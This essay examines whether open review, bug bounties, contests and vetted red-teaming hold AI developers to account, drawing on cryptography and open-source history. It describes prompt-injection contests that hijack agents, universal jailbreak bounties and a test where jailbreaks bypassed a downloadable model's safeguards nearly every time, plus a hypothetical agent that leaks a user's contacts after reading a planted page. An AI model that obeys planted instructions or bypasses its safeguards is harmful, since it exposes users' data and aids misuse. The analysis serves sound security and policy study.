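# Open review and public red-teaming of AI safety designs: does outside scrutiny hold developers to account?

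## What open review is and what accountability requires

Open review is the practice of publishing a safety design, a safety argument or a working system and inviting anyone to criticise or attack it. In artificial intelligence, the developer may be a large laboratory or one person who posts a design on a web page. Much of the work done in response is called red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta's *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. By the 1980s, the US National Security Agency was using red teams against classified computer systems. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest red-teaming exercise on AI.

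The usual reason for inviting outside scrutiny is that outsiders cannot otherwise check a developer's claims. OpenAI made this point in an early summary of ways to verify such claims, noting that people outside a company struggle to tell whether its systems reflect its published ethical principles. It recommended third-party audits, red-teaming, payments for reported safety problems and incident sharing, among other measures. Whether any of these makes a developer accountable depends on the terms of the invitation, which vary considerably.

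### The forms an invitation takes

The least demanding form of open review is a published design with a request for comments. Readers get a document and perhaps code, but usually no running system. They reply with objections or red-team scenarios, which describe situations where the design might fail. Some developers publish a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The most useful reply to a safety case is a defeater, a specific doubt that would undermine a step in the argument if it were true. The author alone decides whether a comment has merit, and a request may receive no comments. For example, an independent researcher posted the full specification of *Verok V6*, a scheme for containing AI by structure rather than by training, and asked alignment researchers whether it was feasible, but the post shows no replies.

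In a prize contest, the organiser supplies a target and a definition of success, and contestants submit attacks that work. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a current example with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI. Contestants try to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material that the agents will read. Gray Swan, the security firm that runs the contest, builds the simulated environments, sets the rules and bars people who break them. In August 2025, OpenAI let contestants attack a model whose weights anyone could download. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, puts that prize fund at $500,000. The judges were to be experts from OpenAI and other leading laboratories, according to Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD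 vulnerability search competition*.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. The largest sums go to conventional software security. Pogorelec reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) that OpenAI now pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical finding, or $172,000 with bonuses. Small projects offer bounties too. In *The Partnership Covenant*, Sean offered $5,000 to $50,000 to anyone who could bypass a one-person hardware safety device without physical access. Sean was also asking for $150,000 in donations to pay for the prototype and the bounties.

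Companies handle jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, separately and much less openly. OpenAI (2026) excludes them from its public Safety Bug Bounty and runs private campaigns instead. One of these, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten of the company's questions on biological and chemical dangers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted applicants a set of harmful questions and free access to a model and its safeguard classifiers, the separate AI systems that block harmful requests and outputs. The company pays up to $35,000 for a jailbreak, according to an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. Both companies require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

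A standing report channel is a form or an address that stays open whether or not money is on offer. Outsiders get no special access, but they do get some assurances, often including safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks for the type and severity of the flaw, the steps that reproduce it and a working demonstration. Its *Public vulnerability reporting* page provides a separate form through which anyone can report a universal jailbreak for biological threats. The company that receives a report judges it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve reporting systems belonging to developers, security agencies and incident databases. Three let the reporter stay anonymous and nine allowed public disclosure. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

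In a call for proofs or counterexamples, the developer publishes a mathematical model of the system and a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. Outsiders return a proof that the model meets the specification, or a case in which it does not. This is called formal verification. A computer can usually check the proof, so nobody has to trust the developer's opinion of it, though the developer still chooses the specification. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a similar contest that calls for algorithms rather than proofs. Entrants estimate the behaviour of randomly generated neural networks, ideally without running them on many sample inputs. Scores determine some of the prizes. Under Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the organisers award two more, of $10,000 and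 $20,000, at their discretion, to the method they think most improves understanding.

### How independent the reviewers are

"Outsider" covers people in very different positions. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, place evaluators on a spectrum. First-party reviewers work for the developer, like the OpenAI engineers who use the company's own models to look for vulnerabilities. Second-party reviewers work under contract, and third-party reviewers have no contract with the developer. Longpre and Appel stress that there are grey areas throughout.

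Bounties and contests fall mostly into the grey areas. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was an outsider, a Melbourne lawyer with a knack for misleading models. But Gray Swan also runs private contests for the laboratories, Kahn reports, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models with the guardrails removed. This is vetted review, in which chosen outsiders receive private access under agreed conditions. Researchers in Anthropic's jailbreak programme are in a similar position, since they can choose a line of attack but cannot describe it afterwards. For accountability, the freedom to publish probably matters more than who pays, because testers, paid or unpaid, can embarrass the developer only if they can publish.

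### The path of a flaw report

Suppose a pharmacist uses an AI agent to compare suppliers' prices. After reading one supplier's page, the agent sends her contact list to a stranger. She has found a flaw, which Longpre and colleagues define as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Because the harm has already happened, it is also an incident.

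Her report might never reach the developer. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and that developers often keep two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. A pharmacist is unlikely to know more about where to report. If she finds the right form, and the developer follows the rules Anthropic published for its security bounty in May 2026, she will receive an acknowledgement within three business days.

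Staff then triage the report, deciding whether it is in scope, how serious it is and whether they have seen it before. They can reject it for falling below a threshold. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of hijacked agents only when the attack works at least half the time. A flaw that appears on one attempt in five would not qualify, although it would still be useful to an attacker with thousands of potential victims. Staff can also close a report as a duplicate. Anthropic pays only for the first report that it can fully reproduce, and in the same policy it warned that it would probably close certain reports about its coding tool as duplicates because a broader repair was already under way. That may be sensible engineering, but the reporter has to trust Anthropic about the broader repair.

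Engineers then try to reproduce the failure. They need to know the model, its version, whether the reporter reached it through a website or another company's product, and where the reporter was. Longpre and colleagues found that most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. The same prompt can also produce different outputs, so Longpre and Appel recommend that reporters state how often the bad output appears. Anthropic pays nothing for a report that lacks enough detail to reproduce the problem.

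If the flaw is real, the developer has to fix it and test again. Anthropic promises to act "to the extent feasible" and to make its best efforts to keep the reporter informed. It does not promise to let the reporter try the repaired system before it closes the case. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless organisations track each finding, fix it and verify that the fix has not created new problems.

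A report can stall at publication, the last step, even after the flaw has been fixed. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to say nothing until they have its written confirmation, and sets no deadline for giving it. The company does follow a timetable when its own researchers find flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy has a target of seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and the company aims to take a finding to an outside body if the software's maintainer has not answered within 15 days.

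When a flaw is reported to one developer, others may not hear of it, though their agents may share it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors. Their remedy, FLARE-AI, is an open-source form that can send one report to many recipients. Longpre and Appel propose a coordination centre that would route reports and set publication dates.

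### What accountability requires

The standard definition of accountability comes from the study of government. To establish when European institutions could properly be called accountable, Mark Bovens (2007) defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars of algorithmic systems still use this definition, including in *Accountability Capture* (2025).

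Some of the conditions are easier to meet than they look. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as in Bovens's example of voluntary audits. Bad publicity counts as a consequence, and so does a penalty imposed by someone other than the forum. Consequences must be possible, but they don't have to follow. Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine what the actor discloses. He also excludes consultation, because it gathers opinions before a decision, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

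| Invitation | Developer's duty to explain | Outsiders' power to question | Who judges what | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for comments | None, unless the author promises replies | Anyone may ask; the author may ignore them | Readers judge the design | Loss of reputation, if there are readers |
| Prize contest | None as a rule | Contestants probe the system, not the company's decisions | Organiser or panel judges the attacks | Bad publicity, if results come out |
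| Bug bounty | Self-imposed: confirm the flaw, keep the reporter informed | Limited to the reporter's own case | Developer judges the report | Publicity, within the limits on disclosure |
| Standing report channel | As for a bounty, where a policy exists | As for a bounty | Recipient judges the report | As for a bounty |
| Call for proofs | Developer must state its claim exactly | Anyone may look for a counterexample | Proof checker judges the proof | Public refutation of the claim |

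By this test, a bug bounty mostly makes the reporter accountable to the developer. The reporter must justify her claim with evidence and reproducible steps, while the developer asks the questions, judges the report and decides the reward. The developer has some duties in return, but they are limited and it wrote them itself. The strongest consequence an outsider can impose is publicity, which the disclosure terms restrict. Anthropic's jailbreak programme restricts disclosure even of flaws the company has already resolved.

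Testing a system is also different from examining its maker's conduct. A successful attack shows that a safeguard failed, but it does not oblige anyone to explain why the company released the product when it did or what it knew at the time. A forum in Bovens's sense would ask those questions. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) extends his model to algorithmic systems by adding the public as a third party beside developers and regulators. An open invitation connects the developer directly with the public but does not involve the regulator.

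The invitations can still be useful. Bovens separates three purposes of accountability: democratic control, preventing the abuse of power, and helping an organisation learn from its mistakes. An arrangement can serve one well and another badly. A bounty that leads to repairs helps a company learn, even if it gives nobody any power over the company.

### Four views of the practice

Defenders of open review, including Longpre and Appel, believe that thousands of independent researchers can find and help fix flaws faster than developers working alone. They think the practice lacks legal protection for researchers and a proper system for handling reports.

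Others think vetted review works better, because selected reviewers can examine models without safeguards and dangerous findings that no developer could responsibly release to the public. They accept some secrecy so that reviewers can look more closely.

Critics of voluntary schemes object that inviting outsiders to review a design does not make a company accountable, however many take part. They want someone outside the company to have the power to demand answers and impose a penalty.

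Advocates of formal verification want outsiders to check proofs as well as hunt for failures, since a failed attack shows only that one attempt did not work. In its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, says it wants code, scientific models and control systems to come with quantitative guarantees of correctness.

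## The case for open review, and its record in cryptography and open-source software

People who favour open review usually point to cryptography and open-source software, where designers have published their work and invited attacks for decades. They argue that attackers will learn the design anyway, that many independent reviewers find more flaws than a few do, and that public exposure discourages neglect. Most of the evidence against these arguments also comes from those two fields.

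### The reasons for publishing a design

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in Paris, listed requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system should need no secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without trouble. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, as cryptographers now call it, all the secrecy lies in the key, a short piece of information that users can replace in minutes. A design is much harder to replace because it sits in thousands of machines and manuals, and sooner or later someone will steal it, buy it or work it out. If security depends on hiding the design, one leak compromises every copy. A designer who relies only on the key loses little by publishing, and friendly experts can then look for mistakes before enemies find them.

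AI safeguards fit this principle only in part. Information about them leaks too, since anyone with an account can probe a model and learn how its defences behave. But most safeguards have no equivalent of a secret key that the developer could replace after a leak. Someone who obtained a copy of a safeguard classifier could test millions of prompts against it in private. A developer can publish how the safeguard works and what it should withstand while keeping the classifier private, but reviewers then have less to work with than someone who had stolen the classifier.

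Programmers call the second reason Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Eric Raymond coined the phrase "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999). In his longer version, a large enough group of testers and co-developers will quickly pin down almost any problem, and one of them will find the fix obvious. A writer for Microsoft observed that the longer version isn't limited to open source or to people reading code. It also covers people who only use a program or attack it from outside, so the argument can extend to contests in which people attack AI models whose inner workings stay private.

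The law depends heavily on reviewers being independent. Suppose each reviewer has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw. If 100 reviewers work independently, the probability that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If they all learned the subject from the same courses, run the same tools and look in the same places, so that together they count as only 10 independent reviewers, the probability falls to 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

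Open review depends on the reviewers' skill as well as their number. If 100 reviewers each have an independent 2% chance of finding a flaw, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of them finds it. A specialist with a 50% chance is as likely to find it as about 34 of these reviewers combined. If the flaw depends on mathematics that none of them knows, each reviewer's chance is close to zero and adding more reviewers barely helps. Most systems also have more than one flaw. If there are 20, and the group has an 87% chance of finding each, it finds all 20 only about 6% of the time, and an attacker may need just one that it missed.

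The third reason is that open review changes the developer's incentives. A company that keeps its design private can postpone a repair without anyone noticing. Once a flaw is public, customers, journalists and competitors know about it too, and software vendors tend to patch faster when they face a publication date. Engineers may also take more care from the start if they expect experts to read their work. These incentives depend on somebody actually reading it, and on the developer having customers or a reputation to lose.

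### NIST's cipher competitions

The best evidence for open review comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets encryption standards for the federal government and, in practice, for much of the world. When NIST needs a new cipher, it publishes a call stating what the cipher must do and how hard it must be to break. Teams submit full specifications, with code and an argument that the cipher is secure, and NIST publishes them all. Anyone may attack the submissions and comment on them. After a year or more, NIST drops some candidates, lets the remaining teams make changes and opens another round. NIST used this process to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which now protects most encrypted data, from 15 candidates.

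In 2016 NIST asked for algorithms that could withstand a large quantum computer, which would break most of the public-key encryption then in use. It posted 69 complete submissions the following year. According to Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), breaking a candidate had to take at least as much computing as finding a 128-bit AES key by trial, which NIST put at 2^143 basic operations on an ordinary computer. Each team also had to name the security property it was claiming, for example that nobody could forge a signature. Because the target was exact, other people could check whether a supposed break was real.

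Many of the attackers were competitors, who had both the expertise to find faults and a strong motive to publish them. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who helped design several of the candidates, wrote to NIST on behalf of one team in *NTRU Prime round3 official comment* (2020). He said the team had correctly predicted security failures in submissions from its own branch of mathematics, and he blamed those failures on needless complications.

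Two of the breaks came very late. Rainbow, a digital signature scheme, was among the last three candidates in its category by early 2022. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt had proposed it in 2005, so cryptographers had had 17 years to attack it. Ward Beullens then showed, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, how to work out the secret key from the public one. At Rainbow's lowest security level, this took an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop. NIST dropped the scheme. Beullens's employer, IBM Research, reported in an article with the same title as the paper that the attack won an award for early-career researchers at Crypto, one of the field's main conferences.

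SIKE, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, failed more completely. It rested on a scheme from 2011, and NIST advanced it to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. Twenty-five days later, Doge Protocol (2022), a user of NIST's public forum, posted a link in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* to a new paper by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven. Two days after that, Sutherland (2022) reported in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that their code solved a scaled-down version of SIKE, which carried a $50,000 prize from Microsoft, in less than five minutes on one processor core. The code broke the lowest official security level in under an hour and the highest in about 20 hours. A later version of their paper, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, gives a time of about ten minutes for the lowest level.

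In a talk on the attack, Castryck and Decru (2023) listed earlier reviewers' attacks on unusual versions of the scheme and on versions that reused a key, along with general methods too slow to threaten it. Those reviewers were missing a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, long before the scheme existed. For eleven years, the people studying SIKE and its parent had in effect been trying similar approaches, so adding more reviewers of the same kind might not have helped.

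Bernstein tallied how the 69 submissions had fared by 1 November 2023. He called a cipher broken if its smallest proposed version was known to be easier to crack than AES-128, even if no one had carried out the attack.

| Submissions | Number | Known to be broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Still unbroken at the end of round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Those NIST took into round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |
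| Unbroken, but left out by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

In one respect this is a strong record. Outsiders broke 21 designs in about a year, before anyone depended on them, and most of the teams behind those designs were professional cryptographers who believed their work was sound. But the second row shows that surviving review does not prove a design secure. A design that had withstood a year of public attack by some of the best specialists in the world still had a one-in-four chance of failing within the next five years. Bernstein warns that the true failure rates could be much higher, because the count excludes breaks that haven't been found.

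The last two rows are harder to interpret. The designs NIST preferred did worse than those it passed over, and Bernstein calculates that chance alone would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. However, his calculation treats each failure as independent, and he concedes that four of the chosen designs were broken together. He suggests that NIST may have favoured speed over security, and also that its choices drew more attackers, so the other designs look safer only because fewer people tried to break them. Several attacks worked equally well on chosen and rejected designs, which is some evidence against the second explanation. Bernstein is an interested party because he competed in the contest, but he published his data and scripts for others to check.

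He also complains that NIST did not explain 17 of its rejections, and that some of its documents came out only through freedom-of-information lawsuits. In the competition, the ciphers faced far more public questioning than NIST did.

### Heartbleed and the missing reviewers

OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code that many websites use to protect passwords and payments. In April 2014 its developers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private data, including passwords and card numbers, from a server's memory. The flaw had been in the released code for more than two years. By one estimate it affected about 17% of secure web servers, or around half a million.

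Anyone could have read OpenSSL's code, but hardly anyone had the job of reading it. Only one person, Stephen Henson, worked on the project full time, and he approved well over half of the changes to more than 450,000 lines of code. The project received about $2,000 a year in donations. Some people thought Heartbleed had refuted Linus's law, but Raymond replied that in this case "there weren't any eyeballs". That may well be true, but it makes the law less useful. If every long-lived flaw is taken to show only that too few people looked, no flaw can count against the law, and someone who publishes a design cannot tell whether enough people have read it.

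Exposure eventually made neglect expensive, though companies that had been using the code for free paid most of the cost. Within weeks, 13 of them, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to support critical open-source projects. By the end of 2016, OpenSSL's developers were making three times as many changes a month, had simplified the code and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The longer list of known flaws was a sign of health, since a project can also have few reported flaws because nobody is looking for them.

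Robert Glass, a software engineer and author, had called Linus's law a fallacy in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003), a decade before Heartbleed. He saw no evidence for it. Research on code review suggested that two to four reviewers were useful and that additional ones found new bugs at a much lower rate, as expected when reviewers find many of the same bugs. Idan Amit and Dror Feitelson (2020) later found some evidence for the law in Google's open-source projects, where the most popular ones fixed bugs at a rate 27% higher than the less popular ones. Google is unlikely to write worse code for its popular projects, so the extra users and contributors were probably finding more of the bugs.

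Studies specifically of security are less encouraging. Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, compared known vulnerabilities in a version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with records of who had changed each file. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to contain a vulnerability than the rest. The following year, Meneely and Williams added two other open-source projects and found that files changed by six or more developers were at least four times more likely to have one. These figures are for people who changed the code, who can introduce flaws as well as spot them, and difficult files probably attract more developers.

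In 2014 Andrew Meneely and another group of colleagues studied reviewers directly, using 159,254 code reviews from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped to fix security flaws. The correlation with the number of reviewers could still reflect the difficulty of the code. The finding about experience is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with the cryptographic record, in which a few specialists made the important breaks.

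### How long flaws survive in public code

Even if outsiders keep finding flaws, the software may not become much safer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people go on finding flaws in a given program at the same rate for years. That would mean searching and patching hardly reduce the number of flaws left.

In 2006 Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years back to the version that introduced them. Of these, 87 (62%) had been there since the start of the study, even though the developers had already carried out an extensive security audit. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, which suggests that fewer were left to find. Still, half of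 the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found, and the study's statistical model implied that about a third were still undiscovered at the end. The study also did not measure how many people were searching, so some of the decline may reflect fading interest.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added the Firefox browser. Both programs had fewer vulnerabilities per line of code as they aged, though newly written code was not reliably safer than old code. Half of OpenBSD's flaws lasted more than 477 days, and a tenth lasted more than seven years. Firefox's flaws had a shorter median life of 308 days. The researchers tentatively attributed this to Firefox's larger community of developers, its test releases and its bug-tracking system. This modestly supports Linus's law, although Firefox also had almost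 ten times as many flaws per line. Qu (2026) found that 125,000 bugs in the Linux kernel had stayed hidden for an average of 2.1 years.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its AI models had found flaws in public code that all these reviewers had missed. The model worked almost entirely without human help, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that would let a stranger crash a machine over the network. The faulty feature dates from 1998, when the data in both OpenBSD studies begin, so the flaw was present for nearly the whole period they cover. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that security researchers have tested heavily and written papers on testing. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several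 dozen other findings.

Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues also had to deal with overlap among reviewers. A thousand copies of one model are far from independent and, without direction, might report the same bug hundreds of times. The researchers therefore told each copy to concentrate on a different file.

The search soon produced more findings than people could check and fix. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026), the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects by 22 May. Outside security firms had checked 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or about 91%. The projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports and made 97 fixes.

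These results show that code can be public for decades without being reviewed for all that time. They also give developers a new reason to publish, because Anthropic could search this code without asking permission, and competent review is now much cheaper. It is cheaper for attackers too, so a small project that publishes its code can now expect someone to read it with a model, but cannot control who does.

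### Which AI safety designs meet the conditions

Open review worked best in NIST's cryptography competitions, where reviewers had a precise target, experts examined the designs, breaking one earned prestige, and there was a long delay before deployment. Before Heartbleed, few experts examined OpenSSL, and its code was deployed without such a delay. AI safety designs usually have only some of these advantages.

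When Castryck and Decru recovered SIKE's secret keys, its designers could not reply that it was still secure in some broader sense. A few invitations to attack AI safety measures are nearly as definite. OpenAI's ten-question jailbreak bounty and Sean's bounty on a hardware safety device both have a clear test of success. A claim that a model is honest, or that a containment scheme is feasible, gives an attacker nothing definite to break, and its author can explain away almost any objection. A precise target can still be the wrong one. Critics of NIST's competition for SHA-3, a standard for producing digital fingerprints of data, say that it required a uselessly high level of one kind of security, which led to a slower algorithm. With AI, the target is more often too narrow, since a model that withstands ten test questions may still fail on others.

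Whether a design gets expert attention depends mostly on who asks for it. A large laboratory can attract skilled attackers with prize money and a famous model, but a one-person project usually can't, and the lack of response to *Verok V6* is probably typical. AI reviewers may narrow this gap, but Carlini and his colleagues chose a type of flaw that software can confirm automatically. If a model produces 50 objections to a safety argument, someone still has to decide which are right.

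Good cryptographers will spend months attacking a design without a contract or a fee because they can build a career on published attacks. AI researchers can also publish attacks on models, and contests rank their best performers. The non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's private jailbreak programmes remove much of this incentive. The companies offer money instead, which may attract capable people but does less to build a field in which researchers learn from each other's attacks.

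Large AI developers are worst at meeting the condition of delay, which requires them to hold back a design until outsiders have had time to attack it. NIST issued its call in 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024. Rainbow and SIKE both failed in between, with almost no harm to the public. Other projects have waited too, including TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic, and Swiss electronic voting. AI laboratories mostly invite attacks on models that are already in use or about to be, and they replace models so quickly that several generations would pass during a review as long as NIST's. Small projects often meet the condition without trying because they have nothing to deploy, but they can wait years without attracting the experts that large laboratories can generally get.

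NIST had another advantage. It had no product of its own in the contest, and it could drop Rainbow and still choose three other signature schemes. An AI company that invites attacks on its main model is judging its own product, and usually has no finished alternative. If outsiders find a serious flaw just before release, the company must either delay the release or go ahead despite the flaw.

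## The case for vetted reviewers with private access

Cryptographers could publish every attack they found in NIST's competitions because hardly anyone was using the ciphers yet. Flaws in AI models usually turn up in products already on sale, and a full report may also serve as instructions for misuse. Some people prefer vetted review mainly because it can keep the dangerous details private.

They also doubt that people without private access can learn much. Someone with an ordinary account can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a safeguard classifier, what the model would do without the classifier, or how close the developer's own testers came to breaking it. A safety case may depend on that evidence, and the developer often has good reason to withhold it. The full record of a test of the model's knowledge of biological weapons, for example, would include the questions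 and the model's correct answers. A vetted reviewer can read the record under a confidentiality agreement and judge whether it supports the developer's claim.

Open invitations can also attract many people and teach the developer little. In 2022 OpenAI ran a public contest for feedback on ChatGPT's bad outputs. It received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. According to *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 report by the think tank Rethink Priorities, one researcher thought OpenAI's staff learned nothing valuable from the entries, but mostly blamed how OpenAI had set up the contest.

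### When publishing a weakness helps defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics used arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica to show that holding the model back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) objected in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the critics had applied a conclusion from computer security to AI without checking whether the same conditions held.

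Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends on whether they can use what they read and whether they would have found the weakness anyway, on their own or from each other. If they would have found it a week later, publication gains them only a week. Publication therefore most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

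Publication helps defenders if a good fix exists, if publishing brings more people to work on it, and if the fix can reach everyone at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe reject one common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think a researcher should ask what rule she would want her whole field to follow.

Ordinary software flaws do well on this test because attackers can often find them unaided, programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates carry it to most users. Locks do badly because their flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system in every affected building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Some biological research does worse still because defenders may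 have no remedy. For example, scientists still had no vaccine for HIV when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble locks more than software in many cases. They cite criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would damage security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. But they were mainly discussing research that gives people a new capability. When a report shows that a safeguard has failed, the balance between the benefit and harm of publishing it depends heavily on where the model runs and what the model gave away.

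### Hosted models, downloadable weights and biological findings

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards and protect every user at once. How quickly it can find a change that works is less certain. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a superficial change can remove a weakness or whether the weakness lies in the fundamentals of the system, and blocking one jailbreak may leave close variants working. Rethink Priorities expected bounties to achieve less in AI than in software for this reason. Still, the company can do something about a reported flaw, so it makes sense for a researcher to report it privately and publish after the repair, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Waiting becomes harder to justify the longer the company takes, since anyone with an account can look for the same flaw.

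A model with downloadable weights is different, because the developer cannot recall the copies. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested one such model, V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All three work at FAR.AI, an organisation that red-teams AI systems. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but their attacks got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area they tried, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. While jailbroken, the model kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

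None of the three attacks required machine learning expertise, and the slowest took about two and a half hours of work. The quickest took 15 minutes because a jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model, already posted on social media, worked on the new model without changes. DeepSeek could still add filters to its own hosted service, which the researchers used for their tests, but not to copies on other people's computers.

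FAR.AI's policy is to tell the developer about flaws that can be patched and to share unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. In this case the policy mostly agrees with Shevlane and Dafoe's approach, even though they count the lack of a fix as a reason against publishing. Attackers already had the best jailbreak, and Struppek and colleagues gave success rates and an outline of each attack. Attackers therefore learned little from the report, but it warned companies that might build on the model, and those companies can put their own classifiers in front of it. It also gave DeepSeek a reason to do better next time. If the researchers had discovered a jailbreak that few others could have found, publishing a working copy would have been much harder to defend, because it would have helped attackers for as long as anyone kept the weights.

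Suppose a tester gets a hosted model to describe an unpublished way of making a virus more dangerous. She has found both a jailbreak and a dangerous biological method. The company might block the jailbreak in days, but the method works without the model, so a software update couldn't undo its publication. Publishing it would help people with enough training to follow the method but not to devise it, and a vaccine might take years or never arrive. This is the strongest case for vetted review. Even then, the tester could safely tell the public that the safeguard failed, how much effort it took to break and how long the company took to repair it.

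### Rescorla's argument against looking for flaws

The cybersecurity researcher Eric Rescorla went further and doubted that finding and disclosing routine software flaws was worthwhile, even when the announcement came with a patch. A flaw that nobody knows about does no harm. Once the vendor announces it, attackers learn of it too, and many users take months to install the patch.

Rescorla put this as a comparison of costs. Let C_pub be the harm from attacks after the announcement, C_priv the extra harm if attackers find the flaw first and exploit it secretly, and p the probability that they ever find it. Disclosure costs C_pub for certain. Silence costs p(C_priv + C_pub) on average, because attackers may never find the flaw. Disclosure therefore reduces harm only if:

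p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If public attacks would cost $1 million and secret ones a further $200,000, disclosing a flaw reduces expected losses only if p, the chance that an attacker would otherwise find it, is above 83%. Rescorla thought p was usually far lower, because two people searching at random through a vast number of flaws will rarely find the same one. His most favourable estimate was that half of a program's flaws come to light in about 2.5 years. Later studies of OpenBSD, by Ozment and Schechter, and of Firefox, by Shi and colleagues, also suggest that the number of remaining flaws falls slowly.

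Other researchers measured how often different people find the same flaw. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, checked Microsoft's security bulletins and confirmed that 14 of the 182 flaws with a named finder had at least two independent finders. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, assembled more than 2,600 flaws from several vendors. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, used reports on Firefox and Chromium up to 2022. The research institute RAND studied flaws that their finders had kept secret, and the security firm Flashpoint quotes its results. The last column below gives the smallest C_priv, as a multiple of C_pub, that would justify disclosure at each rate, calculated with Rescorla's formula.

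| Source | Flaws | Found again independently | C_priv needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft, 2002–2004 | 7.7% | 12 × C_pub |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, stable releases | 8.6% | 11 × C_pub |
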